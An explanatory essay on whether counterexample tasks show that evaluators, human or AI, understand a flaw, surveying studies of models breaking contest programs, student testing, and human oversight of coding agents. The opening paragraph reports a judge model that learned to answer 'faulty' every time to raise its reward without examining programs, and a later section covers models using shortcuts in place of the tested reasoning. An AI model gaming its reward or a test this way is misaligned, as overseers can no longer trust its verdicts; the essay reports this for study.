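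AI systems can also learn to give the same answer every time. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a model to judge whether programs written for coding contests were correct. In one trial run, they rewarded it only for correct verdicts, and 85% of the training programs were faulty. Its reward rose during training, but its accuracy on a separate set of programs stayed between 56% and 58%. Its use of code-running tools fell from about five times per program to less than once. Apparently it had learned to answer "faulty" without examining the program. For the final version, the researchers gave most of the reward for rejecting a program only if the model produced an input that made the program fail.

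### What a failing input has to do

Some counterexamples are much harder to guess than others. Software testing researchers explain why with three conditions for a visible failure. The input must reach the faulty code and corrupt the program's state (the values the program holds at that moment), and the error must carry through to the output.

*Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that should find the median of three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. One line stores *y* where it should store *x*. The program reaches that line only if *y* ≤ *x* < *z*. To bring in the last condition, suppose the program then reports only whether the median is above 5. The table gives the share of random inputs, with numbers from 1 to 10, that get at least as far as each example.

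| *x*, *y*, *z* | What happens | Share of inputs that get this far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 3, 5 | Reaches the faulty line, but *x* and *y* are equal, so the stored value is right | 16.5% |
| 2, 1, 3 | Stores 1 instead of 2, but neither is above 5, so the report is right | 12% |
| 7, 1, 9 | Stores 1 instead of 7 and wrongly reports that the median isn't above 5 | 5% |

Trying twenty random inputs would break this program about 64% of the time, even if the tester had never read it. Random search works when all three conditions are common, but fails if any one of them is rare.

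In real software, reaching a fault is usually easier than exposing it. Abou Assi and colleagues examined 395 real defects and the tests developers had written for the programs. For every test that failed, at least 60 reached the defect and passed anyway, and about 38 passed even though they had corrupted the program's state. These figures show that an input can easily run faulty code without exposing the fault, but they don't give the odds of a blind search, because developers don't write tests at random. *Magma* (2020), a benchmark for tools that search for bugs with automatically generated inputs, accordingly counts the bugs a tool reaches separately from the ones it triggers.

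The coin program is easy to break by guessing because two of the conditions are always met. Every amount runs the faulty step, and the program never takes back a coin, so a bad choice always shows up in the final payment. The guesser only has to find an amount on which the program chooses badly.

The code that finds the largest number in a list gives a wrong output only if every number is negative, so a longer random list is less likely to expose the error. Two random whole numbers from −10 to 10 are both negative about 23% of the time, while ten are all negative about once in 1,700 lists. Somebody who understands the flaw can write down ten negative numbers as easily as two. A tester can therefore ask for a long list, which makes a blind guess very unlikely to succeed without making the task harder for people who understand. An evaluator who only remembers that the critique mentioned negative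 numbers could still pass.

A searcher also has to notice that an output is wrong. Li and Offutt added this to the model as a fourth condition, according to *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019). Noticing is trivial if a grading program reports every failure, but an evaluator working alone would need to know the right answer for each input or have a correct program to compare with.

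### Random tests against contest programs

In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how often blind guessing breaks real programs while building REFUTE, a benchmark made from wrong solutions that people had submitted to Codeforces, a programming contest site. The task is essentially Kumar's Refute problem set for AI models, again without a critique.

The researchers wanted to remove programs that anybody could break without reading them. They had a Gemini model write random test generators from the problem statements alone, and ran each generator for up to a minute. The tests broke 58 of the 403 programs (14%). An evaluator with a computer and a correct solution could have found counterexamples to those programs the same way, without reading them.

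They also removed 21 programs, about 6% of the rest, in which the author had planted a trap. Each gave a wrong answer only if one particular, unlikely number appeared in the input. Contestants earn points for breaking each other's programs, so the traps were perhaps bait. Random search would almost never find such a number, but anyone who reads the code can see it and copy it into an input. Success on one of these programs therefore shows that the finder read the code, but not that they understood the algorithm or even the problem.

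That left 324 programs. The best models of early 2025 found counterexamples for fewer than 10% of them, whether they answered a single prompt or worked as agents that could run code. Judging by their contest ratings, the strongest could solve nearly half of the same problems from scratch. Sinha and colleagues concluded that finding a counterexample can be harder for a model than solving the problem. Giving the models a correct solution barely helped when they had to find the counterexample by reasoning.

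Access to the official solution helped the models more when they searched for counterexamples. The researchers asked them to write programs that tried random inputs and compared the faulty program's answers with correct ones. DeepSeek-V3 found counterexamples for 4.0% of the faulty programs when it had to write its own solution for the comparison, and for 15.1% when it could use the official one. So the filter didn't stop search from working on the benchmark, though these searches weren't blind, because the models could read the faulty code. When models wrote their own solutions, about 35% of attempts ended with an input that didn't work, mostly because the model's solution was wrong.

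### Scores in 2026

The REFUTE scores are now out of date. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that analyses a program, runs experiments on it and gets several attempts to break it. *Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces UOJ-Bench, which uses programs from a Chinese contest site. Some contain overt errors, which the site's standard tests catch, and others contain covert errors, which those tests missed and another user later exposed. In October 2026, Deng and colleagues tested newer models on the UOJ-Bench programs and on a new set called USACO-Judge.

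| Study | Programs | Best model | Share broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sinha and colleagues | REFUTE | o3-mini | about 9% |
| Shi and colleagues | passed weak tests, failed official ones | DeepSeek V3.2 | 65% |
| Xu and colleagues | UOJ-Bench, overt errors | Gemini 3 Pro | 61% |
| Xu and colleagues | UOJ-Bench, covert errors | Gemini 3 Pro | 44% |
| Deng and colleagues | UOJ-Bench, covert errors | GPT-5.5 | 77% |
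| Deng and colleagues | USACO-Judge, harder problems | GPT-5.5 | 92% |

Only the two rows for covert errors describe the same programs. Shi and colleagues' agent, for example, had up to five rounds of attempts, and its test set still included programs that random tests could break. Even so, the overall change is far too large to be explained by the choice of programs. GPT-5.5 broke 81.5% of the faulty programs in Deng and colleagues' two sets combined, and Claude Opus 4.8 broke 75.7%, with one attempt per program and without running any code.

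These scores don't show how much of the success comes from understanding. Shi and colleagues argue that breaking programs is a reasoning task, because DeepSeek V3.2's success rate fell from 65% to 24% when they turned off its step-by-step reasoning. That is good evidence against pure luck, but the model might be using the reasoning to build awkward inputs rather than to find the particular fault. Another of their results supports this possibility. When they removed the component of their agent that studies the faulty program and plans the attack, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell only from 51.4% to 49.9%, whereas removing the repeated attempts lowered it by 4.8 points. The rest of the agent could still read the program, so the small drop doesn't mean that the code was irrelevant.

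A pass is weaker evidence of understanding when the evaluator has had many attempts. Xu and colleagues let Gemini 3 Pro try up to 100 times on each of 100 programs with covert errors, and it broke 93 of them. A guesser with a 2.6% chance of success on each try would do equally well. Gemini is much better than that, since it broke 44% at the first attempt, but the 93% figure alone doesn't show this. A tester who allows retries should record how many the evaluator used.

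Xu and colleagues also found that telling a model why its last attempt had failed helped it little more than letting it start again. When an input was valid but didn't work, the feedback was only the program's output, which was correct, so even a model that understood the flaw might have learned little from the near miss. The same model did benefit from feedback when its task was to repair the program.

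### Adding programs with nothing wrong

Every program in UOJ-Bench's program-breaking task is faulty. USACO-Judge includes controls: a third of its 900 programs are correct.

On the harder problems, GPT-5.5 accepted only about 80% of the correct programs used as controls, and Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 68%. These models find most real faults, but they also report faults that don't exist, which a test using only faulty programs would not reveal. Requiring a counterexample catches the false reports, because no valid input breaks a correct program. It would also catch a human evaluator who has learned that critiques are usually right and rejects whatever a critic attacks. A tester could include some correct programs with mistaken critiques and see whether the evaluator still claims to have a failing case.

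### What a counterexample proves

A valid failing input proves that a program is wrong, no matter how it was found. Xu and colleagues had models search for failing inputs to 5,060 programs that had passed every known test. Most of the programs were written for problems on which users had often broken each other's solutions. With repeated attempts, GPT-OSS-120B, a small and cheap model, found errors in more than 10% of the programs. Nobody had to trust the model's judgment, because the contest site's software checked each input.

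It is much harder to tell from a counterexample whether its finder understood the flaw. Deng and colleagues come closest to measuring a likelihood ratio. For each program it rejects, their trained model, Arbiter, writes a diagnosis and an input meant to break the program. Three competitive programmers judged 400 of these diagnoses. When the diagnosis was correct, the input broke the program 71.6% of the time. When the diagnosis was wrong or too vague to be useful, the input broke it 10.3% of the time. The ratio is about 7, and both rates are close to the 70% and 10% invented for the first section's example.

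The match is mostly an accident of how the programmers labelled the diagnoses. Of the 68 wrong or vague ones, 37 claimed a bug in a program that had earned full marks. The programmers counted such a claim as wrong if no working input backed it up, so those 37 lacked a working input almost by definition. Another 21 concerned programs that didn't compile, which the researchers left out of the comparison, and 3 called a faulty program correct, so they came with no input. That leaves at most 7 diagnoses that were wrong or vague about a real fault. A rate of 10.3% among so few cases means three or four successes, and practically all of them must have come from those 7.

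An evaluator who has read a correct critique is always dealing with a real fault, so the relevant figure is roughly half of 7 cases. That sample is too small for a precise estimate, but it does not support 10%. The audit does show that people or models who imagine a fault can rarely produce a failing input.

It also includes a clear case in which Arbiter found a bug without knowing why the program failed. The program should have given each of two positions a probability of 1/2, but on Arbiter's input it gave each 3/4, for an impossible total of 3/2. Arbiter reported the error but could only speculate about what in the code had caused it. Of its 163 correct bug reports, 12 described only the symptom in this way, while 134 identified the code responsible.

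Xu and colleagues' results allow another rough estimate, if one treats a successful repair as a separate sign of understanding. Gemini 3 Pro tried both to break and to repair 216 programs with covert errors. It broke 60% of the programs it could repair and 33% of those it couldn't, a ratio of only 1.8. The true ratio could well be higher, since a model may see the error but botch the repair. Still, Gemini couldn't repair 37 of the 99 programs it broke.

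How an evaluator found a counterexample can be better evidence of understanding than the counterexample itself. Arbiter once examined a program for a contest problem about cows playing rock, paper, scissors. The program had passed all the official tests, and Arbiter first ran 2,000 random cases without finding a failure. It then noticed a loop whose length was the square of the number of cows with the same strategy, so it gave all 200,000 cows the same strategy, which made the program attempt 40 billion steps. Small random cases couldn't have done this. However, an experienced contestant might submit the same input without knowing about the loop, out of a habit of trying the largest allowed input with every item identical.

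### Search tools and AI assistants

Whether a search counts as cheating depends on what the tester wants to know. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) count a method for solving a scientific problem as a shortcut if it replaces the step that the problem was meant to test. The same method can be legitimate elsewhere. One of their problems gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes that multiply to it. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried nearby primes until a set matched. The answer was right, but the problem was supposed to test number theory. By this standard, random search is a good way to find out whether a program is faulty, but its success is poor evidence that the searcher has understood a critique.

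Ren and colleagues found that such shortcuts produced between 8.2% and 44.1% of correct answers, depending on the model. The share rose with difficulty, from 2.2% on ordinary problems to 28.3% on Olympiad problems and 37.4% on a set of very hard ones. Making a counterexample task harder may therefore push evaluators towards search instead of understanding. An instruction that discouraged shortcuts and let models decline to answer helped somewhat. On a hard set of mathematics problems, it cut the share of correct answers from 50.6% to 37.3%, while the share that were both correct and properly derived fell only from 41.2% to 35.2%.

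An evaluator with web access may be able to look up a failing input instead of finding one itself. *Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) contains 288,617 inputs that broke solutions to 5,578 contest problems. A tester can avoid this by writing a new faulty program instead of borrowing one.

Help from an AI assistant is harder to prevent through task design. Deng and colleagues estimate that examining a program costs about 29 cents with GPT-5.5 and half a cent with Arbiter. Suppose such help lets 95% of the people who understand a critique, and 80% of those who only remember it, submit a failing case. The counterexample would still prove that the program is wrong, but a pass would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, which is worse than the invented figure for restatement.

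Asking for more than a single case can recover some information. *AutoCodeSherpa* (Kang, Ruan and Roychoudhury, 2025) describes a system that explains a bug by stating which inputs trigger it, what goes wrong inside the program and what shows in the output. Software can then check the statement on many random inputs. An evaluator who found the amount 10 by luck might claim that the coin program fails on every even amount above 4, and a check would soon find that it works on 8. Explaining what goes wrong inside the program is harder. With 10, the mistake is using a second 4, which leaves 2 to pay in ones, when two 3s would have covered the rest.

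The assistant could supply that answer too. If the evaluator will always have the assistant at work, it makes sense to test the two together, since people will rely on their joint verdict. If the tester wants to know what the evaluator understands, the evaluator can use any tools to find the failing case, but should then predict without them what would happen if the coins changed.

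## Whether an evaluator can understand a flaw and still fail the task

An evaluator who understands a flaw may still fail a task that asks for a case exposing it. Suppose code that should return the largest number in a non-empty list starts its stored value at 0. One evaluator offers an empty list, because the code would return a number that isn't there, but forgets that the task rules out empty lists. Another offers −3, −7 but loses track and says the code returns −7. A third writes "any list of negative numbers", which describes every failing case but isn't a list. A fourth writes that the code should start from the first number in the list, which fixes the code but doesn't show that it was wrong. A strict grading program would fail all four, though each seems to understand the flaw.

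Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, but researchers have studied the demands that caused these four failures: reading the specification, tracing the code, producing a valid input and knowing what counts as a refutation.

### Tracing the code and choosing an input

The closest classroom figures come from students who weren't given a critique. In *BugSpotter*, Pădurean, Denny and Singla (2024) gave 741 students near the end of an introductory programming course one buggy program for each of three problems. For the programs with bugs written by a language model, the success rates were 67.2%, 40.5% and 39.2%. Many of the students who failed may never have spotted the bug, so these figures don't show how many understood it but still failed.

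Besides giving a failing input, students in the exercise also had to state what the buggy program and a correct one would each output, and a mistake in either meant failure. In one example, a program should say whether a list has more positive or more negative numbers, counting only those before the first 0. The student offers the list 1, −2, 0 and correctly says that the right output is "Equal", but the answer fails because the student wrongly says that the buggy program prints "Negative". If the task had asked only for a list, this answer might well have passed.

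Asking for both outputs makes a lucky guess less likely, but it also makes people who understand the flaw more likely to fail because of a mistake. If they get each of the three parts right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, only about 73% of them would pass.

Slips should be more common when the code is hard to follow. Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, had five professional engineers agree on a difficulty ranking of eight pieces of code, then gave the same code to 44 students. The students' results on questions about what the code does with a given input matched the ranking best, and their response times matched it better than their accuracy did. Summaries in the students' own words matched the ranking only weakly.

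The study ranked code rather than readers, so it doesn't show which task best identifies people who understand. But it suggests that a task that requires tracing will partly measure how hard the code is to trace. If there is a time limit, people who would have answered correctly but slowly may fail. The weak result for summaries is harder to interpret, because people may be able to summarise code without tracing every step, or the marks for summaries may be less reliable.

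Choosing an input that reveals a flaw is a separate skill from understanding the flaw, and many students aren't in the habit of doing it. *Enhancing Software Testing Education* (2025) examined how students changed their tests on two programming assignments. On one assignment, it counted 189 instances of students testing only valid inputs and 166 of students reusing values that the program already handled correctly. On the other, the counts were 162 and 82. Someone with these habits could understand a critique and still choose an ordinary input that doesn't reveal the flaw.

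Learning to test better could lead an evaluator to make a different mistake: submitting an invalid input as a counterexample. Good testers try invalid inputs to check that a program handles them, but those inputs don't count in a counterexample task.

### Reading the specification

Kumar and colleagues, whose working group is studying Refute problems in India, distinguish difficulty understanding the code from difficulty understanding the task. Code-level difficulty includes thinking of candidate inputs and tracing the code on them. Task-level difficulty comes from how the specification is worded, for example how abstract or precise it is. The group expects task-level difficulty to matter particularly in India, where many students learn computing in their second or third language. These students don't have to write an explanation in English to answer a Refute problem, but they still have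 to read the specification.

The group plans to compare versions of a problem that differ in only one way. Two specifications might describe the same task at different levels of abstraction, or two programs might do the same thing with different numbers of branches. If students do worse with one specification although the code is the same, the wording must be responsible. The results are not yet available. The group scheduled discussion of a draft framework for a conference on 3–5 December 2026, with further work until March 2027.

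Misreading a specification can stop a capable student from solving a problem. *Readings*, a set of course notes on computing education, describes two students who had to count the positive and negative numbers in a list. They counted even and odd numbers instead, as in an earlier exercise, and grew frustrated as their programs kept failing the tests. Once they reread the question, they solved it quickly.

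One could argue that failing such people is fair. A program is faulty only in relation to what it should do, so someone who has misread the specification hasn't fully understood the flaw. This argument is good if the evaluator's job is to decide whether the program meets its specification, but weaker if the tester wants to know whether the evaluator followed the critic's reasoning. The person who offered the empty list knew that a stored value of 0 could wrongly remain at the end, and had forgotten only a condition that the tester could have printed next to the question.

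Evaluators who have read a critique probably misread specifications less often than students do, because a critique usually states what the program should have done. But the critique is also one more text to read for people who struggle with the language.

### Checking the specification first

A tester can check separately whether an evaluator has understood the specification. *Executable Examples for Programming Problem Comprehension* (Wrenn and Krishnamurthi, 2019) describes Examplar, a tool that lets students check their own understanding before they write a program. Students write example inputs with the outputs they expect. The tool runs these against correct programs, which should agree with every example, and against buggy programs, which should disagree with at least one.

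The buggy programs represent likely misunderstandings. If the task is to find a median, one might compute the mean instead. A student who writes that the list 1, 2, 3 should give 2 is right, but the mean is also 2, so the example doesn't show that the student knows the difference. The list 1, 2, 6 is a better example because its median is 2 and its mean is 3.

Wrenn and Krishnamurthi introduced Examplar in an American university course with 67 students in 2018 and compared the students' work with the previous year's. On five comparable assignments, the share of final test suites that a correct program would fail, or that wouldn't run, fell from 30.3% to 6.7%. The suites were no less thorough, catching 91.0% of buggy programs on average, compared with 89.2% the year before. The share of students' own programs that were correct rose from 63.2% to 68.2% across a slightly larger set of assignments,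 but that difference could be due to chance.

The fall in invalid tests is impressive, but some of it was almost automatic. Examplar showed students in advance whether their tests would pass the validity check used in grading, so a student could delete a rejected example without learning why it was wrong. A clear improvement in the students' programs would have been better evidence that they understood the tasks, but it remained uncertain whether the programs improved. The students in the two years may also have differed in other ways.

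Kumar (2022), in *Privately Executable Examples*, built a version that runs on the student's own computer, so that the instructor sees only the final examples. The computer also holds the correct program, scrambled so that beginners can't realistically read it. In an Indian programming course, 97 students wrote examples for two problems, using the private version for one and a server for the other. The problem assigned to each version was swapped for about half the students. While writing their examples, students could run them only against a correct program. Kumar later used classmates' buggy programs to measure how thorough the examples were.

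| Problem and version | Students whose examples ran | Buggy programs caught, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sorted lists, server | 93% | 52% |
| Sorted lists, private | 76% | 52% |
| Permutations, server | 96% | 59% |
| Permutations, private | 81% | 60% |

On both problems, students' examples were equally thorough with either version, but the share of students who submitted code that wouldn't run was 15 to 18 percentage points higher with the private version. Kumar suspects an unfamiliar command line and a basic text editor. If so, a sizeable share of students failed for reasons unrelated to the problem itself. A tester who wants a failing case should therefore accept it in the simplest possible form, such as a list typed into a box.

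The students' requests for help also support the concern about language. One problem asked for the inverse of a permutation, and some students took "inverse" to mean "reverse", even though the specification defined the word and gave an example. Some needed an explanation in a language they knew better. On the other problem, students asked what the program should return for a list with fewer than two numbers. They had expected 0, but the right answer was 2, the code for a list sorted in both directions. Some found the 2 by trial and error and still wanted to know why it was correct, so students can pass this kind of check without understanding the answer.

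A simpler check is to ask for the right output on one given input. In a controlled experiment by Prather, Pettit and colleagues (2019), students who received extra support of this kind understood the question better and were more likely to complete the program. Wrong answers can also show how students misread a task. In *Making Hay from Wheats*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2022) grouped students' incorrect examples by meaning and found misreadings that experts had overlooked. They also found that some of the misunderstandings the experts had planned for seldom occurred.

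### Correcting a statement instead of refuting it

In mathematics, people often respond to a false statement by correcting it. When researchers asked more than 2,000 seventh and eighth graders whether a quadrilateral with one pair of opposite right angles must be a rectangle, 32% of the seventh graders and 16% of the eighth graders disagreed but justified their answer with a different conclusion instead of a counterexample. One counterexample is a kite made by joining two mirror-image 3-4-5 right triangles along their longest sides.

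University students do this too. In a British real analysis course, 173 students judged three false statements and gave "a counterexample or a brief reason" for each one they rejected. The percentages below are shares of all 173 students. Most of the others wrongly accepted the statement or gave an answer that fitted neither column.

| False statement | Gave a counterexample | Only corrected the statement |
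| --- | --- | --- |
| If *x* < 3, then 1/*x* > 1/3 | 73% | 3% |
| The absolute value of *a* + *b* is always less than the sum of the absolute values of *a* and *b* | 50% | 25% |
| A sequence is increasing exactly when no term is smaller than the term two places before it | 21% | 42% |

For the first statement, *x* = −2 is enough, since 1/*x* is then −1/2. The third requires a whole sequence, such as 1, 3, 2, 4, 3, 5, ..., which falls at every second step although no term is smaller than the one two places earlier. Most of these students clearly knew how to use a counterexample when one was easy to find. They may have corrected the statement instead when a counterexample was harder to find, or when they remembered the right version from the course. The instructions may also have encouraged corrections by allowing a "brief reason".

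A correction doesn't prove that the original statement is false, because both could be true. "If 0 < *x* < 3, then 1/*x* > 1/3" is correct, but it doesn't cover negative *x*. Many students missed this distinction. When they saw a counterexample and a correction to the first statement side by side, 69% called both valid, and only 26% accepted the counterexample alone. Some may have meant only that the correction was true. 31% chose the correction when asked which was better.

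Whether a correction shows understanding depends on where it came from. A student who adds "0 < *x*" to the first statement has probably seen that it fails for negative numbers. A student who corrects the third by writing that no term is smaller than the one before it may only be repeating the definition from a lecture. The tester can ask both students for a case that the original statement covers and the correction excludes. The first student can offer −2 almost immediately, while the second still has to find a sequence.

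Similarly, if an evaluator writes only that the code should start from the first number in the list, the tester could ask for a list on which the repaired code and the original give different answers.

The counterexample task also slightly reflects general skill in logic. Students who did better on a separate test of reasoning with "if" statements tended to give more counterexamples, but the correlation was only .27, so scores on that test account for about 7% of the variation in the number of counterexamples.

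### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists call an underlying ability *competence* and what a person does with it on a particular occasion *performance*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she doesn't understand the wording of the question. Similarly, a language model that can't answer in the required format may still assign a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one.

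The distinction is easy to abuse, because someone could blame any failure on the test. A tester can guard against this by removing the suspected obstacle and asking again. If an evaluator made a tracing mistake and still can't find a failing case when a computer does the tracing, the mistake wasn't the only problem.

For the code that finds the largest number, the tester could lower the demands in several ways:

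- **Offer candidate inputs.** The evaluator chooses from 0, 5; −3, 5; 4, −9; and the single number −2. Only the last makes the code fail, and someone who merely remembers that the critique mentioned negative numbers has three lists to choose from.
- **Show a worked trace.** The tester goes through the code on a list that it handles correctly, such as 2, 5, where the stored value changes from 0 to 2 and then to 5. This shows how the code runs without supplying a failing case.
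- **Provide a tool.** The evaluator can run the faulty code but has to say what the right output would be. A tool that also announced failures would let the evaluator search blindly.
- **Follow up in conversation.** The tester tells the person who offered an empty list that the list must contain a number, and asks for another. Someone who understands the flaw should need only a moment to say −1.

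Some evidence suggests that conversation can change the result. Written answers from some high-attaining secondary students suggested that they thought a statement could have both a proof and a counterexample. When researchers interviewed students about their answers, the students recognised the inconsistency. An interviewer can also give the answer away by accident, so the tester should say only which requirement the evaluator missed.

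These remedies also help people who only remember the critique. The table compares two easier versions of the task with the first section's figures for constructing a case, again assuming that half of the evaluators understand the flaw.

| Task (all figures invented) | Pass rate if they understand | Pass rate if they only remember | Belief after a pass | Belief after a fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
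| Construct a case unaided | 70% | 10% | 88% | 25% |
| Construct a case with a tool and a clear specification | 90% | 15% | 86% | 11% |
| Choose from four candidates | 95% | 35% | 73% | 7% |

With these figures, the tool and the clear specification make a failure much stronger evidence and barely weaken a pass. Letting evaluators choose from candidates strengthens the evidence from a failure further, but makes a pass much weaker evidence because they can guess. It therefore makes sense to ask evaluators to construct a failing case first and offer the candidates only to those who can't. The reverse order would show everyone what a failing case looks like.

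Evaluators who work in a second language need help with unfamiliar words, which a tool or a trace won't explain. The tester can translate the specification and the critique, or let the evaluator ask what a term means, without revealing where the code fails.

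## Whether passing the test goes with sound verdicts

An evaluator can pass a test on a critique and still misjudge the work. Someone may correctly predict that the greedy coin program fails on 10, then overlook the same flaw in the next program. Testers want people whose verdicts they can rely on, so they need to know whether evaluators who pass the test give sounder verdicts than those who fail.

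Nobody seems to have measured this with critiques. The closest evidence comes from research on explanations of AI systems, in which people read how a system works and then have to show what they learned.

### Predicting a system and judging it

In the prediction task, which researchers in this field call *forward simulation*, the user sees an input, often with an explanation, and predicts the system's output. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) also describes a task closer to constructing a counterexample, in which the user changes one attribute of a case to make the system's answer change. Most of the evidence concerns prediction, partly because prediction tasks are easier to run with many people. Hase and Bansal (2020) gave that reason in *Evaluating Explainable AI* for having users predict the effect of an edit rather than invent an edit themselves.

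Their participants were undergraduates. They predicted whether neural networks would classify film reviews as positive or negative, and people as earning more or less than $50,000. In one test, students studied 16 examples and predicted the network's answers on new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and made their predictions again for the same cases. In the other test, they saw an input and the network's answer, then predicted the network's answer to an edited version, first without an explanation and then with one. The network was wrong on half the cases, so students couldn't do well just by working out the true answer.

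The researchers collected 2,166 predictions on five kinds of explanation. Only two of their 20 comparisons showed a clear improvement. Listing the features that weighed most in a decision raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, and showing a similar known case raised accuracy on edited inputs by 9.5 points. About one comparison in 20 would look significant by chance, so even these results are uncertain. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies a similar before-and-after design to language models' explanations of themselves.

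Students also rated how well each explanation showed why the network had answered as it did. Those ratings didn't reliably predict whether the students got the next answer right. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 on a seven-point scale was associated with anything from a 2.9-point fall in accuracy to a 5.2-point rise. Asking evaluators whether they found a critique enlightening therefore can't replace the test.

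A newer experiment, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested prediction and explanation in the same people. It showed 200 participants jagged curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, depending on whether one short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley. A heatmap marked that stretch, more accurately for some groups of participants than for others. Of the 51 people with fully accurate heatmaps, 23 predicted at least 16 of 20 decisions correctly, which someone guessing would do about once in 170 attempts. Of those 23, 12 stated the rule correctly, nine stated a wrong rule, and two reported no pattern.

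In the same group, 14 people stated the rule correctly, and 12 of them (86%) predicted well. So did 11 of the other 37 (30%). If stating the rule counts as understanding, good predictions have a likelihood ratio of only about 3. Some of the 11 may have learned the pattern without being able to state it, as Baer and colleagues suggest. The simulated AI was always right, so the study couldn't show whether good predictors would have noticed mistakes.

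In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time. One group of 183 people knew the true fat content and predicted the AI's decision from its explanation. Another group of 102 judged the fat content themselves, 65 of them with both the AI's recommendation and an explanation. The explanation was either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised.

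| What people did | Correct with similar meals | Correct with ingredients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted the AI's decision | 64% | 64% |
| Made their own decision when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Made their own decision when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The prediction scores did not show that people who saw ingredients would miss more of the AI's mistakes. Preferences were also misleading. Most people in the prediction task preferred the AI that showed similar meals, but most people making their own decisions preferred the one that listed ingredients, even though they caught fewer of that AI's errors.

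Buçinca and colleagues suspect that prediction tasks force people to study the explanation, whereas people making their own decisions can ignore it. An evaluator may likewise think through a critique when tested on it, then skim the next one when there is no test. But because different people did the two tasks, the study can't show whether people who predict well also make good decisions. It shows only that prediction scores can fail to identify the more useful kind of explanation.

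People can also know how a system works and still overlook a case where it goes wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a pricing model. People predicted the model's output best when they could see its formula and it used only two features. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

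Skill at prediction probably didn't cause the problem, because the people who saw the formula included those given an eight-feature version, who predicted worst of all. The researchers think the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. When a notice pointed out the combination, seeing the formula no longer made a clear difference. An evaluator who understands a flaw may similarly need a reason to look for it.

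### Checks that couldn't have found the fault

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) reported how 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote code for them. Each person did six short programming tasks. In two of them, the agent's code had a silent defect, one that the supplied checks didn't catch. The participants knew that those checks covered only basic functions, but nobody gave them a critique.

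One program added up a member's charges and ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Testing an approved charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 attempts. In 34 of the 43 failures, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The table shows how far the attempts got.

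| Stage | Attempts out of 71 |
| --- | --- |
| Did some checking beyond the required check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects after a general check or by reading the code. Much of the checking, such as asking the agent to look over its own work, was too generic to help.

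Producing evidence that reveals a defect is close to constructing a failing case. People who produced such evidence fixed the defect in 26 of 35 attempts (74%), compared with 2 of 36 (6%) for those who didn't. This is the best available sign that people who can construct a failing case also reach sound verdicts, but the link is partly automatic, because people can hardly fix a defect they have no evidence of. The evidence and the fix also concern the same program, while a tester wants to know how well someone will judge the next one.

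In five attempts, people saw revealing evidence but misread it. A grading program that accepts any failing input could pass an evaluator who makes this mistake. Asking the evaluator for the correct output would catch some of these cases.

The timing of a test may also matter. People fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 attempts when it came straight after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 attempts came from six people, so the real difference could easily be smaller. But if a recent failure makes people more careful, a test about a flaw may do the same, and verdicts collected immediately afterwards would be better than usual.

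Many professional reviewers say they already rely on something like a prediction task. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners about reviewing code changes. For AI-written changes, 55.2% counted their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence for approval, compared with 28.5% for human-written changes. These are self-reports, and the oversight study shows how easily someone can check the wrong case and feel satisfied. Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 385 developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

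### Naming the flaw and choosing the flawed design

AI evaluators can explain a flaw correctly and still give the wrong verdict. The evidence comes from *Tampered ML*, by Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), a benchmark of 1,858 pairs of machine learning experiment designs. Each pair contains a design from a published paper and a copy with a small edit, typically affecting 2% of the text, that introduces a flaw. The model sees each pair twice, in opposite orders, and has to choose the sounder design each time. Random guessing would be right both times on 25% of pairs. Claude Opus 5 was right both times on 77.9%, and the older Opus 4.6 on about 43%.

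The researchers checked whether models that chose correctly had noticed the planted flaw. They used pairs that a model had got right in only one order, since those successes were the most likely to be luck. Another model compared the reasoning behind each correct choice with a description of the flaw. To earn full credit, the reasoning had to identify the right detail and give the right reason why it was harmful. The share with full credit was above 86% for the more capable models and reached 92% for Opus 4.6.

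Ebadian and colleagues conclude that these correct choices were mostly not flukes, but in every case the same model preferred the flawed design when the order changed. In 801 pairs, 43% of the benchmark, Opus 4.6 correctly explained the flaw in one order and chose the flawed design in the other. It got about as many pairs right in both orders. A tester who saw only the good explanations would have badly overestimated its judgement.

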